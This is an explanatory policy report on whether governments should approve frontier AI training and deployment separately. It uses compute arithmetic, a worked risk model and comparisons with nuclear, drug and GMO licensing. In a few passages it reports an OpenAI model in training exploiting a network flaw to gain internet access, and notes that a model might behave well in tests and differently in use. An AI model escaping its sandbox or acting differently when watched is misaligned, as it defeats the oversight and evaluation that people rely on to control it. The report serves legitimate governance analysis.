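# Separate approval for training and for deploying frontier AI models

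## The stages of a frontier model and where it can be stopped

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend months building one, use it internally, and then offer it to customers. Permission to build a model and permission to let others use it can be granted in one decision or several.

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) describes some of the ways a government could license frontier models. It could grant one licence before development starts, with conditions that apply throughout training and deployment. It could issue separate licences to the owner of the data centre and to the companies that train and deploy the model. Or it could require a licence only for deployment, and refuse it to a developer who had trained the model carelessly. In Smith's example, Microsoft would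 hold a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would apply for a licence to train a model in one of them and need another before customers could use the model.

Choosing among these arrangements requires some knowledge of how a model is developed, because the risks and the evidence change along the way.

### Weights, FLOP and an example model

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Before training, the numbers are random and the model can do nothing useful. During training, the developer's computers feed it text and other data in short pieces called tokens (a word or part of a word) and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. Inference means running the model, for instance to answer a question, and does not change the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Anyone with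 the file and suitable hardware can run or fine-tune the model.

The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers; *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) gives 3.5 × 7.1 as an example. A short formula estimates the total for a language model:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) splits the factor of 6 into two parts. The forward pass, in which the model computes its prediction, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. The backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, takes about 4 FLOP. The factor is approximate, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) puts it between 5 and 8 in practice.

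The word "active" matters because many large models are mixtures of experts, in which only part of the network is used for each token. Training a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, 200 billion of them active per token, on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Wrongly counting all the parameters would give a figure five times as high. The European Union's method also counts only active parameters, according to *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models. The EU AI Act applies a stricter tier of duties above 10^25 FLOP, and the example model exceeds that threshold even if the constant is 5 or 8 instead of 6.

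By the same arithmetic, using or altering a finished model takes far less compute than training it. Inference needs only the forward pass, so a 1,000-token answer from the example model takes about 4 × 10^14 FLOP, one part in 60 billion of the training compute. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, one part in 20,000.

FLOP measures size and is a loose guide to what a model can do. *Data-Centric AI Governance* argues that smaller models, trained with less computation on smaller datasets, can also set the frontier in some capabilities.

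### From the plan to published weights

At the planning stage, the developer chooses the model's size, gathers data and secures chips. There is no model yet to steal or misuse, but a regulator also has very little to judge. The planned parameter count (N) and dataset size (D) give a FLOP estimate, and the developer can describe its security and testing plans, but the model's abilities can only be forecast. Refusing approval at this stage prevents both the benefits and the harms of the later stages. Smith treats hardware as a separate stage, partly because many developers rent it, so a regulator can also deal with the company that supplies it.

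Pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, teaches the model to predict large amounts of data. How long it takes depends on the cluster. At the speed per chip implied by the *Thomson* figures, 10,000 Nvidia B200 chips would pretrain the example model in about three weeks, or about six at the more conservative 30% utilisation that *Thomson* also considers. Anyone who wanted to intervene partway would have to act within that time. The main danger to outsiders at this stage is theft. Smith gives the example of a competing country stealing a frontier model trained on a poorly secured cluster. A stop order during pretraining avoids the remaining computation, but the developer keeps its latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, and can resume from it later.

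Post-training shapes the model's behaviour and adds skills. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two forward passes and one full training step for each token the model generates in these attempts. This is about 10 FLOP per active parameter per token, so a trillion such tokens would add 2 × 10^24 FLOP to the example model's total, a twelfth of the compute used in pretraining.

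That addition can be risky despite its modest size, because a model that practises tasks with software tools can act on other people's systems. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model in training used a flaw in a network configuration to gain limited internet access, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Training can therefore harm outsiders before anyone has to decide whether to deploy the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days later, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Refusing approval at that point would prevent the model from gaining new skills but leave the pretrained weights intact.

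Developers can test a model during training by examining each checkpoint as they save it. From this stage on, the evidence concerns what the model does, whereas at the planning stage it concerned only how large the model would be. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* records that more than 100 outside testers had access to snapshots from different stages of training for several months before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024. If a test goes badly, the developer can halt the run, return to an earlier checkpoint or add safeguards. A good result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because later training can change the model and because, as Smith notes, even leading developers have found new capabilities and safety problems after deployment.

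Next the developer's own staff begin to use the model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to exist inside companies first, and expect that some will never be released. The model now has wider access than it had in training. IT之家 reports that OpenAI employees can connect a model at this stage to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure. This puts the company's own data and systems most directly at risk, along with anyone a leak or break-in would affect. By then the developer has a full set of test results but little experience of the model in long, practical work. If the developer refuses internal deployment, the model stays in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment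 where researchers can keep studying it.

The developer usually then gives access to a small group of selected outsiders, such as testers or trusted customers. It knows who they are and can cut off any of them. In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the US government would approve preview access to GPT-5.6 one customer at a time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. A refusal at this stage does not affect what happens inside the company. In a comment on the GPT-5.6 preview, included in TheZvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, Andrew Curran argued that such controls slow releases while companies can train as fast as before, which widens the gap between public and internal models.

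General availability opens the model to anyone who signs up, through an app or an interface that lets customers' software send it requests. The whole public is now exposed to its mistakes and misuse, and rare failures that testers missed begin to appear. The model can still be stopped because its weights stay on servers the developer controls. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling both for every customer, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

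Once a developer publishes a model's weights, refusing approval cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, so a refusal must come before publication to keep the weights private. Some developers, such as Meta with its Llama models, have let anyone download and modify the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would fill about 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Many developers instead keep the weights private and sell access to the model.

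Models do not always move through these stages once and in order. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* notes that the company can now improve its models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". The stages can also overlap, because *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts fine-tuning and adding safeguards as development. Under that definition, a company that updates a model already on sale in these ways is developing and deploying it at the same time.

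### Gates, criteria and decision bodies

"Separate approval" can mean at least three things: separate gates, separate criteria or separate decision bodies for training and deployment. A gate is a point where work may not continue until a named person or body approves. Criteria are the standards the model and its safeguards must meet at that point. The decision body is whoever says yes or no. A company or a state can separate any of these without separating the others.

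OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development, even if the company has no plan to deploy it.

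The framework does not, however, assign these decisions to separate bodies. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the outcome. In 2023, OpenAI told the UK AI Safety Summit about a more specialised body, a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability level.

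Suppose the developer of the example model holds one review before pretraining and another before release. If both reviews apply the same criteria, the second mostly repeats the first with better evidence. If the criteria differ, the first might assess whether the data centre can withstand a theft attempt, and the second whether the model helps people write malicious software. If the same executives conduct both reviews, they may have spent a great deal on the model by the time they decide whether to release it. A separate body would not have that spending to justify, though it would depend on the developer for most of its information.

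### Notification, assessment and approval

A gate also differs from a duty to report, under which the developer tells an authority what it is doing and carries on. The US executive order of October 2023 took this approach to training. Smith describes its reporting requirements for next-generation models and large computing clusters. President Trump later repealed the order.

Assessment means examining the model and reporting the findings, with no power to stop the work. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators receive checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their findings could embarrass OpenAI or persuade it to wait, but nothing in ITPro's description gives them a veto.

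Only an approval requirement makes developers wait for permission before they proceed. Licensing is approval by a public authority. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* discusses a US regime that would track and license both the creation and the dissemination of frontier models, and concludes that a robust version would almost certainly need new legislation.

The categories are harder to keep apart in practice than on paper. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for frontier models and expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad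 launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The Center is an advocacy group hostile to the administration, but the events it cites do show a company waiting for government approval. Two cases are weaker evidence of a standing rule, and the text that might settle the matter was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), by the same author, returned to the subject. Both cases concerned access to models that already existed, and neither company needed the government's consent to train.

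### Why the question became practical in 2026

In 2026 developers held back both training runs and models that were ready for use. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. It paused training of its most capable models again in September and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It also withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from release. A rule covering only release would not have applied to the training runs, while one covering only the start of training would have applied too early to catch what OpenAI later found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

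## What two separate decisions gain and what they cost

A regulator that decides only once, before training, has to approve the release of a model that does not yet exist. If it instead waits until just before release, the developer has already trained the model and its staff are probably using it. Deciding at both points avoids both problems, but it adds delay, and the second decision comes when the developer has a lot of money at stake.

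### Reasons to decide twice

The main reason for two separate decisions is that tests of a finished model give information that no plan contains. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often learn what an AI system can do only after training, or even after deployment. Governments therefore use training compute as a stand-in for the capabilities they would rather measure. He proposes one gate before training, where the developer would describe the capabilities it expects, and another before release, where the regulator would have independent test results. If those results were bad, the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further post-training instead of making a final refusal.

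*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types, adds that some abilities, such as solving hard mathematics problems, have appeared in sudden jumps. A forecast that extends a smooth trend would miss such a jump. The proposal recommends estimating a model's abilities at successive checkpoints, partly to find out how unpredictable training is.

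Training and release also carry different risks. The main risks before release are theft of the model and the developer's own use of it, while the main risk afterwards is misuse by the public. The two approvals may also apply to different companies. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI?* that the organisations that deploy a model may not have built it, and that their choices about monitoring and safeguards affect the risk. A regulator might want to approve those choices separately, although deployers usually know less about the model than its developer does.

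Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" for the system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies to medicines. The regulator requires a firm to run tests before it proceeds with some further activity, and uses the results to decide whether it may. The regulator's standard is likely to be higher than the firm's own, so the firm has a reason to test more than it otherwise would. A permit to train gives the firm less reason to do so, because there is little to test before training.

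Finally, a separate body that decides on release can shelve a model without admitting an expensive mistake of its own.

### Money already spent

A sunk cost is money that no later decision can recover. In principle, it should not affect the choice between releasing a model and shelving it, because the developer has spent the money either way. People in nuclear regulation have long disagreed about whether decision-makers ignore sunk costs in practice.

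In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission allowed a company to build, but not to operate, an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The Commission's safety advisers had been noncommittal about the design. Three labour unions objected that the Commission had to decide whether the reactor would be safe to operate before anyone built it. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the Commission in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). It held that the law set out a step-by-step procedure, and that a construction permit required only reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run safely at the site. Engineers might solve the remaining problems during construction. The company was building at its own risk, and all parties defending the permit accepted that the Commission could not consider the company's investment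 when deciding whether the reactor could operate.

Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented. He argued that once the company had spent millions, the momentum would be on its side. He wrote, "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same concern when Congress debated the law in 1954. Industry witnesses had complained of the opposite danger, that a company might invest heavily and then fail to get an operating licence.

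These two fears conflict. The more firmly a regulator ignores the money already spent, the more likely it is to refuse approval late, and the more a company risks by building first. A regulator that protects companies from that loss has to relax its safety standard. The majority opinion does not resolve this conflict, because it concerns what officials may lawfully consider, while Douglas was predicting how they would behave.

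In one respect, a late refusal costs an AI developer less than it costs a reactor owner. The developer can retrain the refused model or keep it for research, whereas an idle reactor has few other uses. But investors who expect refusals will demand a higher return or put their money elsewhere, and some of the models they decline to fund would have been safe.

Splitting the decisions between two bodies can also make each review less thorough. The body that approves training may accept a doubtful plan because it expects the release test to catch any problem. The body that approves release may assume that someone has already answered the basic questions. Each may do a little less because it relies on the other, even if neither is careless.

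### A worked example

An invented example shows how much these effects could matter. Suppose that training a model costs 1 unit, releasing a safe model brings benefits worth 5, and releasing a dangerous one does damage worth 40. One model in five is dangerous, and nobody can tell which before training. Not training has a value of zero. If the developer trains a model and releases it untested, the expected value is

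0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 40 − 1 = −5

Without a release test, then, the regulator should refuse permission to train. The regulator could add a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones.

| Outcome | Share of models | Value of each | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe model, released | 72% | +5 | +3.6 |
| Safe model, blocked | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous model, blocked | 18% | 0 | 0 |
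| Dangerous model, released | 2% | −40 | −0.8 |
| Cost of training | 100% | −1 | −1.0 |
| **Total** | | | **+1.8** |

The test turns a loss of 5 into a gain of 1.8. But the developer cannot release 26% of the models it trains, and almost a third of those would have been safe.

How good does the test have to be? If it catches a share c of dangerous models and still blocks 10% of safe ones, the value is

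3.6 − 8(1 − c) − 1

which is zero when c is 67.5%. Below that catch rate, it is better not to train at all. Approving training is therefore sensible only if there is good reason to believe in a test that will take place months later. The required rate also depends heavily on the size of the possible damage. If a dangerous release cost 400 instead of 40, the test would have to catch almost 97% of dangerous models.

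A careful release reviewer cannot make up for a bad decision to train. Suppose the test catches only 60%. Once the model exists, the policy of releasing it if it passes has an expected value of +0.4, which is better than shelving it, so a reviewer who correctly ignores the sunk cost will choose that policy. But the whole project, including the cost of training, has an expected value of −0.6, so training should not have been approved.

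Pressure to release reduces the value of even a good test. Suppose the reviewer gives in and releases a share w of the models that fail the 90% test. Most of these models are dangerous, so the value falls to 1.8 − 6.8w, reaching zero when w is about 26%.

The same arithmetic shows why mutual reliance could be a problem. If the training reviewer becomes less strict, so that 30% of trained models are dangerous instead of 20%, the value falls from 1.8 to 0.95. If the release reviewer becomes less strict instead, catching 80% of dangerous models rather than 90%, the value falls to 1.0. The project is still worthwhile after either change alone, but if both happen, the value falls to −0.25.

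All of this assumes that a dangerous model does no harm until its release. Let q be the share of dangerous models that do their full damage earlier, for example through internal use or theft. The release test can stop 90% of the remaining dangerous models but none of these. The expected damage is then 8q + 0.8(1 − q), and the total value is

1.8 − 7.2q

This is zero when q is 25%. Better release tests would raise that break-even value only a little, to 32.5% even if they caught every dangerous model. If q is above 32.5%, the only remedies are to refuse training or to make the period before release safer.

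Forecasts made before training have an advantage over release tests, because refusing a dangerous model before it is trained also prevents any harm before release and saves the cost of training. In the example, with q at zero, a forecast that caught 87% of dangerous models and wrongly refused 10% of safe ones would be worth about as much as the 90% release test. With q at 25%, the release test is no better than not training, and a forecast would have to catch more than about 65% of dangerous models to be worth using. The case for waiting until release therefore depends on tests being considerably better than forecasts and on most of the harm coming after release.

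### Nuclear plants

The US has tried both a full second decision and a much narrower one in licensing nuclear reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the older procedure, in which the Commission grants a construction permit and later an operating licence. Before construction, the company submits a preliminary account of the design and the site, and the Commission must hold a public hearing. Before operation, the company submits the final design and its emergency procedures, and the Commission holds a hearing only if someone affected asks for one.

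The Shoreham plant on Long Island is a well-known example of what can go wrong. The Long Island Lighting Company ordered the reactor in 1967 and finished it in the mid-1980s. New York State, Suffolk County and the town of Southampton then refused to take part in emergency planning because they believed nearby residents could not evacuate safely in an accident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*, the plant was more than ten years late and had cost $5.5 billion, on an original budget of $75 million.

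The regulator eventually granted the licence. In late 1987 the Commission changed its rules so that it could accept an emergency plan that the company had drawn up alone. Campbell, the chief judge of a federal appeals court, said the new rule let the Commission presume that local officials would do their best to protect the public in a real emergency. His court rejected the legal challenges to the rule in September 1988. The following April the Commission voted 4 to 0 to let Shoreham run at full power. By then the company had agreed with New York State not to operate the plant, and to sell it to the state for $1 in exchange for a decade of rate increases.

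Douglas's prediction fits these events fairly well, since the Commission relaxed a requirement that was keeping a finished plant from getting its licence. But local governments could veto a plant by refusing to plan for an accident, and the Commission might reasonably have wanted to prevent that whatever Shoreham had cost. The Shoreham case alone is not enough to tell which motive mattered more. The operating licence did not save the investment, because the state had enough power to stop the plant by other means.

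The late timing of the dispute was also at least partly avoidable, because whether people could leave that part of Long Island in an emergency depended mostly on the plant's location, which the company chose before it built anything. Changing regulations made the problem worse. Davis (2018), in *Showdown at Shoreham*, relays the company's complaint that new requirements forced it to tear out installed equipment, and that interest on construction loans made up more than a third of the cost. Davis is a nuclear consultant who blames activists for the outcome, and the complaint comes from the company's own brochure, but the weakness is real, because standards can change between two decisions made several years apart.

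Shoreham also began running before anyone had settled its future. In 1985 a federal court declined to block a licence for low-power operation while the full licence was still in doubt, according to ELR's *Cuomo v. NRC* (1985). Over the next two years the reactor produced only about two days' worth of full-power energy, according to the NRC. That was enough to make the plant radioactive, and Davis puts the cost of decommissioning it at $181.5 million. A trial run can create a hazard even if the regulator never grants full approval.

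In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined licence. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, says the change responded to companies' fear of building a plant and then failing to get an operating licence. The application contains nearly all the information that the older procedure required just before operation. It also lists the inspections and tests the company must carry out and the results needed to pass. The Commission still checks those results before the plant can load fuel, but an opponent who wants a hearing at that stage must show that the plant has not met or will not meet the agreed criteria. A separate early site permit can settle emergency planning questions before anyone chooses a reactor design, so the argument about Shoreham would have taken place many years earlier.

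The combined licence keeps a check before operation but removes much of the regulator's discretion at that point. Companies know in advance what they have to prove, and public opponents have to make their main objections early. This works because a reactor's design largely determines how the finished plant will behave, whereas a training plan does not determine a model's abilities in the same way.

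*Certified Safe* proposes a compromise in which the regulator would authorise training on the basis of a plan, then write the detailed requirements for deployment while training was under way. The developer would propose an experiment for each requirement. It would therefore know the standard before the final tests, but not before it started spending money. The paper identifies two serious difficulties: producing a complete list of requirements, and designing experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them.

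### Medicines

Drug regulation took its present form after two disasters. A 1906 US law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from the market, but most needed no approval before sale. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat that contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. It had tested the product's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, according to *Certified Safe*, and in 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. After thalidomide caused birth defects, mainly outside the United States, a 1962 law also required companies to prove that drugs work.

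A company now needs the FDA's permission to test a new drug on people, and again to sell it. Carpenter and Ezell describe the trials in between. Phase I tests for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients. The FDA sees the results at roughly the same time as the company, and uses the resulting file to decide whether to allow the sale. This exposes a limited number of people to an unproven drug to protect the much larger number who might take it later. Most of the cost comes from the trials, and comparatively little from the FDA's decision.

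Companies also have a continuing reason to behave well. Newer drugs usually earn more than older ones, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company depends on the regulator's future decisions. This gives the FDA more influence over a trial than it would have from the power to refuse that one drug. AI companies release models often enough for a similar incentive to develop, if they expect to face the same regulator many times.

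The comparison with AI training is loose. A chemist can generally make a new molecule without asking the FDA, and the first permission concerns its use in people. The nearest equivalent for AI is permission to let people use a new model, which comes after much of the training. Drug regulators can wait that long because an untested drug in a laboratory poses little danger to the public. In the worked example, q would be close to zero. Carpenter and Ezell contrast the many failed drugs that companies leave on the shelf with AI models, which someone might steal or reproduce. They therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, some later modifications, or the data centres that hold the models.

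Drug regulation also shows the risk of approving a product on the promise of later studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, for which companies had agreed to carry out 85 further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of those commitments, or 31%. Companies have much less reason to hurry once they have permission to sell, so a regulator that needs a particular result should usually ask for it before release.

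### Modified organisms

Of the three, the European Union's rules on genetically modified organisms come closest to separate approvals for making something and for releasing it. Directive 2009/41/EC covers the contained use of modified micro-organisms, including work to create them, but permission to create an organism under containment gives no right to release it. The directive divides contained work into four classes by risk, with stricter containment for each higher class. A laboratory can begin the safest work after notifying the national authority, but needs the authority's consent before starting the most dangerous.

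Releasing a modified organism into the environment falls under Directive 2001/18/EC, which has one procedure for experimental releases, such as field trials, and another for placing a product on the market. Under its step-by-step principle, containment becomes looser and the scale larger only if the results of earlier steps support going further. A laboratory has to show that it can contain the organism, while an applicant for release has to show what the organism would do outside.

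The two decisions can also have very different outcomes. By the mid-2020s, European laboratories routinely worked with genetically modified microbes, while farmers in the EU grew only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize called MON 810. Research could continue even though governments disagreed about release. But much of that disagreement came from political opposition, so the contrast is poor evidence that the release reviews identified dangerous crops.

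For AI, the useful idea is to match containment to risk while the work is still going on. In the worked example, this would lower q and so reduce the damage that a release test cannot prevent. Release can be hard to reverse in both cases, since organisms reproduce and people can copy published weights. Choosing the class is harder for AI, because biologists can start from what they know about the original microbe and the genes they add, while an AI developer has much less to go on in predicting how dangerous a larger model will be.

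### Where the comparison with AI fails

Carpenter and Ezell's most basic objection is that AI regulators would have no clearly defined product to approve. A drug regulator approves a particular molecule, and the results from thousands of patients are all evidence about that molecule. An AI developer can fine-tune a model after its review, or connect it to new software that changes what it can do. It is then unclear whether it is still the model the regulator approved, and whether the old test results still apply.

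Regulators also don't know in advance which harms to look for. Doctors have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades and have established ways to measure it. AI testers often rely on red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully, but they mostly try what they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An advanced model might even learn during training to behave well in tests and differently in use.

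The worked example's conclusion depends on knowing the test's catch rate. To be 95% confident that a test catches more than 67.5% of dangerous models, a regulator would have to see it catch eight out of eight. To be equally confident of a catch rate above 90%, the regulator would have to see it catch 29 out of 29. The regulator would already have to know that these models were dangerous, and they would have to be similar enough to the next model for the results to apply to it. Researchers can deliberately build dangerous models to try the test on, but these may be easier to detect than a model whose danger nobody intended. Belfield expects only a few companies to carry out frontier training runs, once or twice a year, so real cases will accumulate slowly.

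A regulator also has to know that a model exists. Companies find it hard to develop and sell a medicine in secret, partly because doctors and insurers need to know what it is. An AI company could train a model without announcing it, or train it in a country with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the companies supplying the very large amounts of computing power needed may notice an unreported training run. Even then, a regulator might know about the company but not all its tests, or about the original model but not a later modification. Other industries face far closer supervision. For example, US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

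Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop and drew on advances in statistics and pharmacology made after it began. Lighter rules, such as requirements to register models and report incidents, could help regulators learn what to test for before they take on the power to refuse approval. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that moving gradually is risky because the most severe harms may create conditions that are hard to escape.

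## Approving a training run before it starts

Most AI training is small and harmless, and no regulator could review all of it. A permit system for training therefore needs a rule for picking out the few runs that might produce a dangerous model, and the rule has to work before the model exists. Nearly every proposal selects runs by the amount of computation the developer plans to use.

### Computation as the trigger

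A developer can estimate a planned run's computation with the formula 6ND, and an inspector can later check the estimate against the chips' running time. A developer could lie about its plans, but *Certified Safe* argues that spending on this scale is hard to hide. The expense also keeps the number of applicants low. Belfield expects frontier regulation to apply to five to ten of the world's largest companies, for which compliance would cost little compared with training. He would raise the threshold over time to keep the group small.

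Laws and proposals repeatedly use two thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The example model takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain and another 0.2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 2.6 times the lower threshold and about a quarter of the higher one. To reach 10^26, the developer would have to double both the active parameters and the training data, to about 400 billion parameters and 42 trillion tokens. The example model would get a full review before training under a permit rule set at 10^25 and no review under one set at 10^26.

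Rules also differ in how strictly they apply the threshold. *Certified Safe* counts pretraining and fine-tuning together towards its threshold of 10^26, which it treats as a guide. The regulator could also require a permit for a run that falls slightly short, or for one with an unusual architecture or unusually strong predicted abilities. This would cover some runs that a fixed threshold would miss, but developers could not be sure in advance whether they needed a permit.

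### What a developer would have to show

*Certified Safe* also details what a permit application would contain. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the US Department of Energy. A developer would first consult the agency informally and report how much computation it planned to use. If that amount exceeded the threshold, the agency would normally appoint a board of independent machine learning experts and senior officials, and the developer would file a Training Authorization Application.

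The application has five parts. The developer describes the model's architecture, its training data and how it expects to deploy the finished model. It gives a timeline that lists the computation for each kind of training. It predicts the model's abilities at successive checkpoints, and sets out the safety measures that will protect against them. Finally, it names the data centres where it will train and store the model, which must be secure enough for a model with the predicted abilities.

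The checkpoint predictions matter most, because they determine how strict the safety and security measures must be. Each prediction comes with a tolerance range, and the developer must support it with data, for example from smaller models. The board can inspect the company and ask for more information. If it cannot verify the developer's reasoning, it is unlikely to approve the application.

Suppose a developer predicts that its model will solve 30% of a set of hacking tasks halfway through training, give or take 5 points. A checkpoint that scores 28% raises no concern, but one that scores 45% means the security measures were designed for a weaker model, and the regulator might pause the run until the developer improves them. *Certified Safe* expects this to encourage honest forecasts, since overpredicting means paying for unnecessary security and underpredicting risks a pause. The incentive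 is weaker for a developer that fears the regulator will refuse to approve the run at all. It may prefer to underpredict, start training and deal with a pause later, when it already has a valuable checkpoint.

If the board is satisfied, it issues a Training Authorization that fixes the model's design, the timeline, the total computation, the data centres and the safety measures. The developer may start training once it has notified the agency. The authorization does not determine whether the model will be released to the public.

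*Certified Safe* accepts that an early version of the system might require approval only before release, and add the training permit later, when models become more attractive to thieves. That order was reasonable in 2024, when theft was the main danger during training. The case for requiring both approvals from the start became stronger in September 2026, when an OpenAI model gained internet access while it was still in training.

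### A gradual route to the same power

Belfield proposes introducing approval in steps. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier runs. Later they would also submit a risk assessment, possibly as a safety case, which is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. The assessment would cover the run's expected capabilities and risks, information security and the testing plan, and outside assessors would comment on it. In the last step, regulators would gain the power to refuse a run, as they already can with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. They would approve a run only if they were confident that the risks were low.

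Belfield argues that sharing a risk assessment would add little work, because companies already plan and check such expensive runs. This argument is more convincing for notification than for approval, because a regulator that can refuse a run needs time to review the assessment, and the chips may sit idle while it does so. At an assumed price of $4 an hour per chip, leaving 10,000 chips unused costs about $6.7 million a week, unless the developer has other work for them.

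Security is a good reason to move gradually. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, but not the most capable states. Requiring that level for a permit at the time would have stopped every frontier training run.

To enforce the rules, Belfield would let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accepted oversight. Auditors could also send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor would learn nothing else about its work. These proposals assume that frontier models will continue to need huge, concentrated data centres, and Belfield says they would be much less compelling if better algorithms,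 or training spread across many sites, removed that need.

### Three licences

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes turning the government institutes that study AI safety into independent national regulators. A licence would be mandatory for training runs above 10^25 FLOP, so the example model would need one. Applicants would have to present plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that became unacceptably dangerous.

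A second licence would require data centres and cloud providers that can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second to track their hardware and check their customers' identities. An Nvidia B200 chip performs about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second at a precision commonly used for training, so about 45 chips would reach this limit. Even at full speed, those chips would need more than three years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Such a low limit would make it hard to hide a large run by dividing it among small sites. But it would also cover many universities and companies that have no plans to train a frontier model, so the regulator would lose much of the advantage of having few applicants.

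A third licence would cover developers who build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if their changes did not significantly increase its abilities. ControlAI does not propose a separate licence for the original developer to release its own model, so the training licence would apparently have to cover both training and release. The regulator could also delete systems and seek criminal penalties if a developer broke certain prohibitions, even below the thresholds. One prohibition, on AI systems improving other AI systems, would outlaw some current practice, since OpenAI says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

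### A developer asks for a veto

By late 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier company Anthropic, supported the idea of a government veto over training. In June he had asked for a power to block or restrict only the deployment of dangerous models, as 杨 reported in *Anthropic CEO：政府应有权阻止、限制高风险新AI模型的部署*. On 30 November Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would combine risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI systems that build their successors, and measures to control the overall pace of development.

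Under the proposal Mathur describes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, a company would have to assess before training whether the model might pursue unwanted goals, whether people could monitor it, and whether its security was adequate. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if they found the risk unacceptable. A model could not cross specified capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Developers would also have to wait before using a much stronger new model to help with research on its successors.

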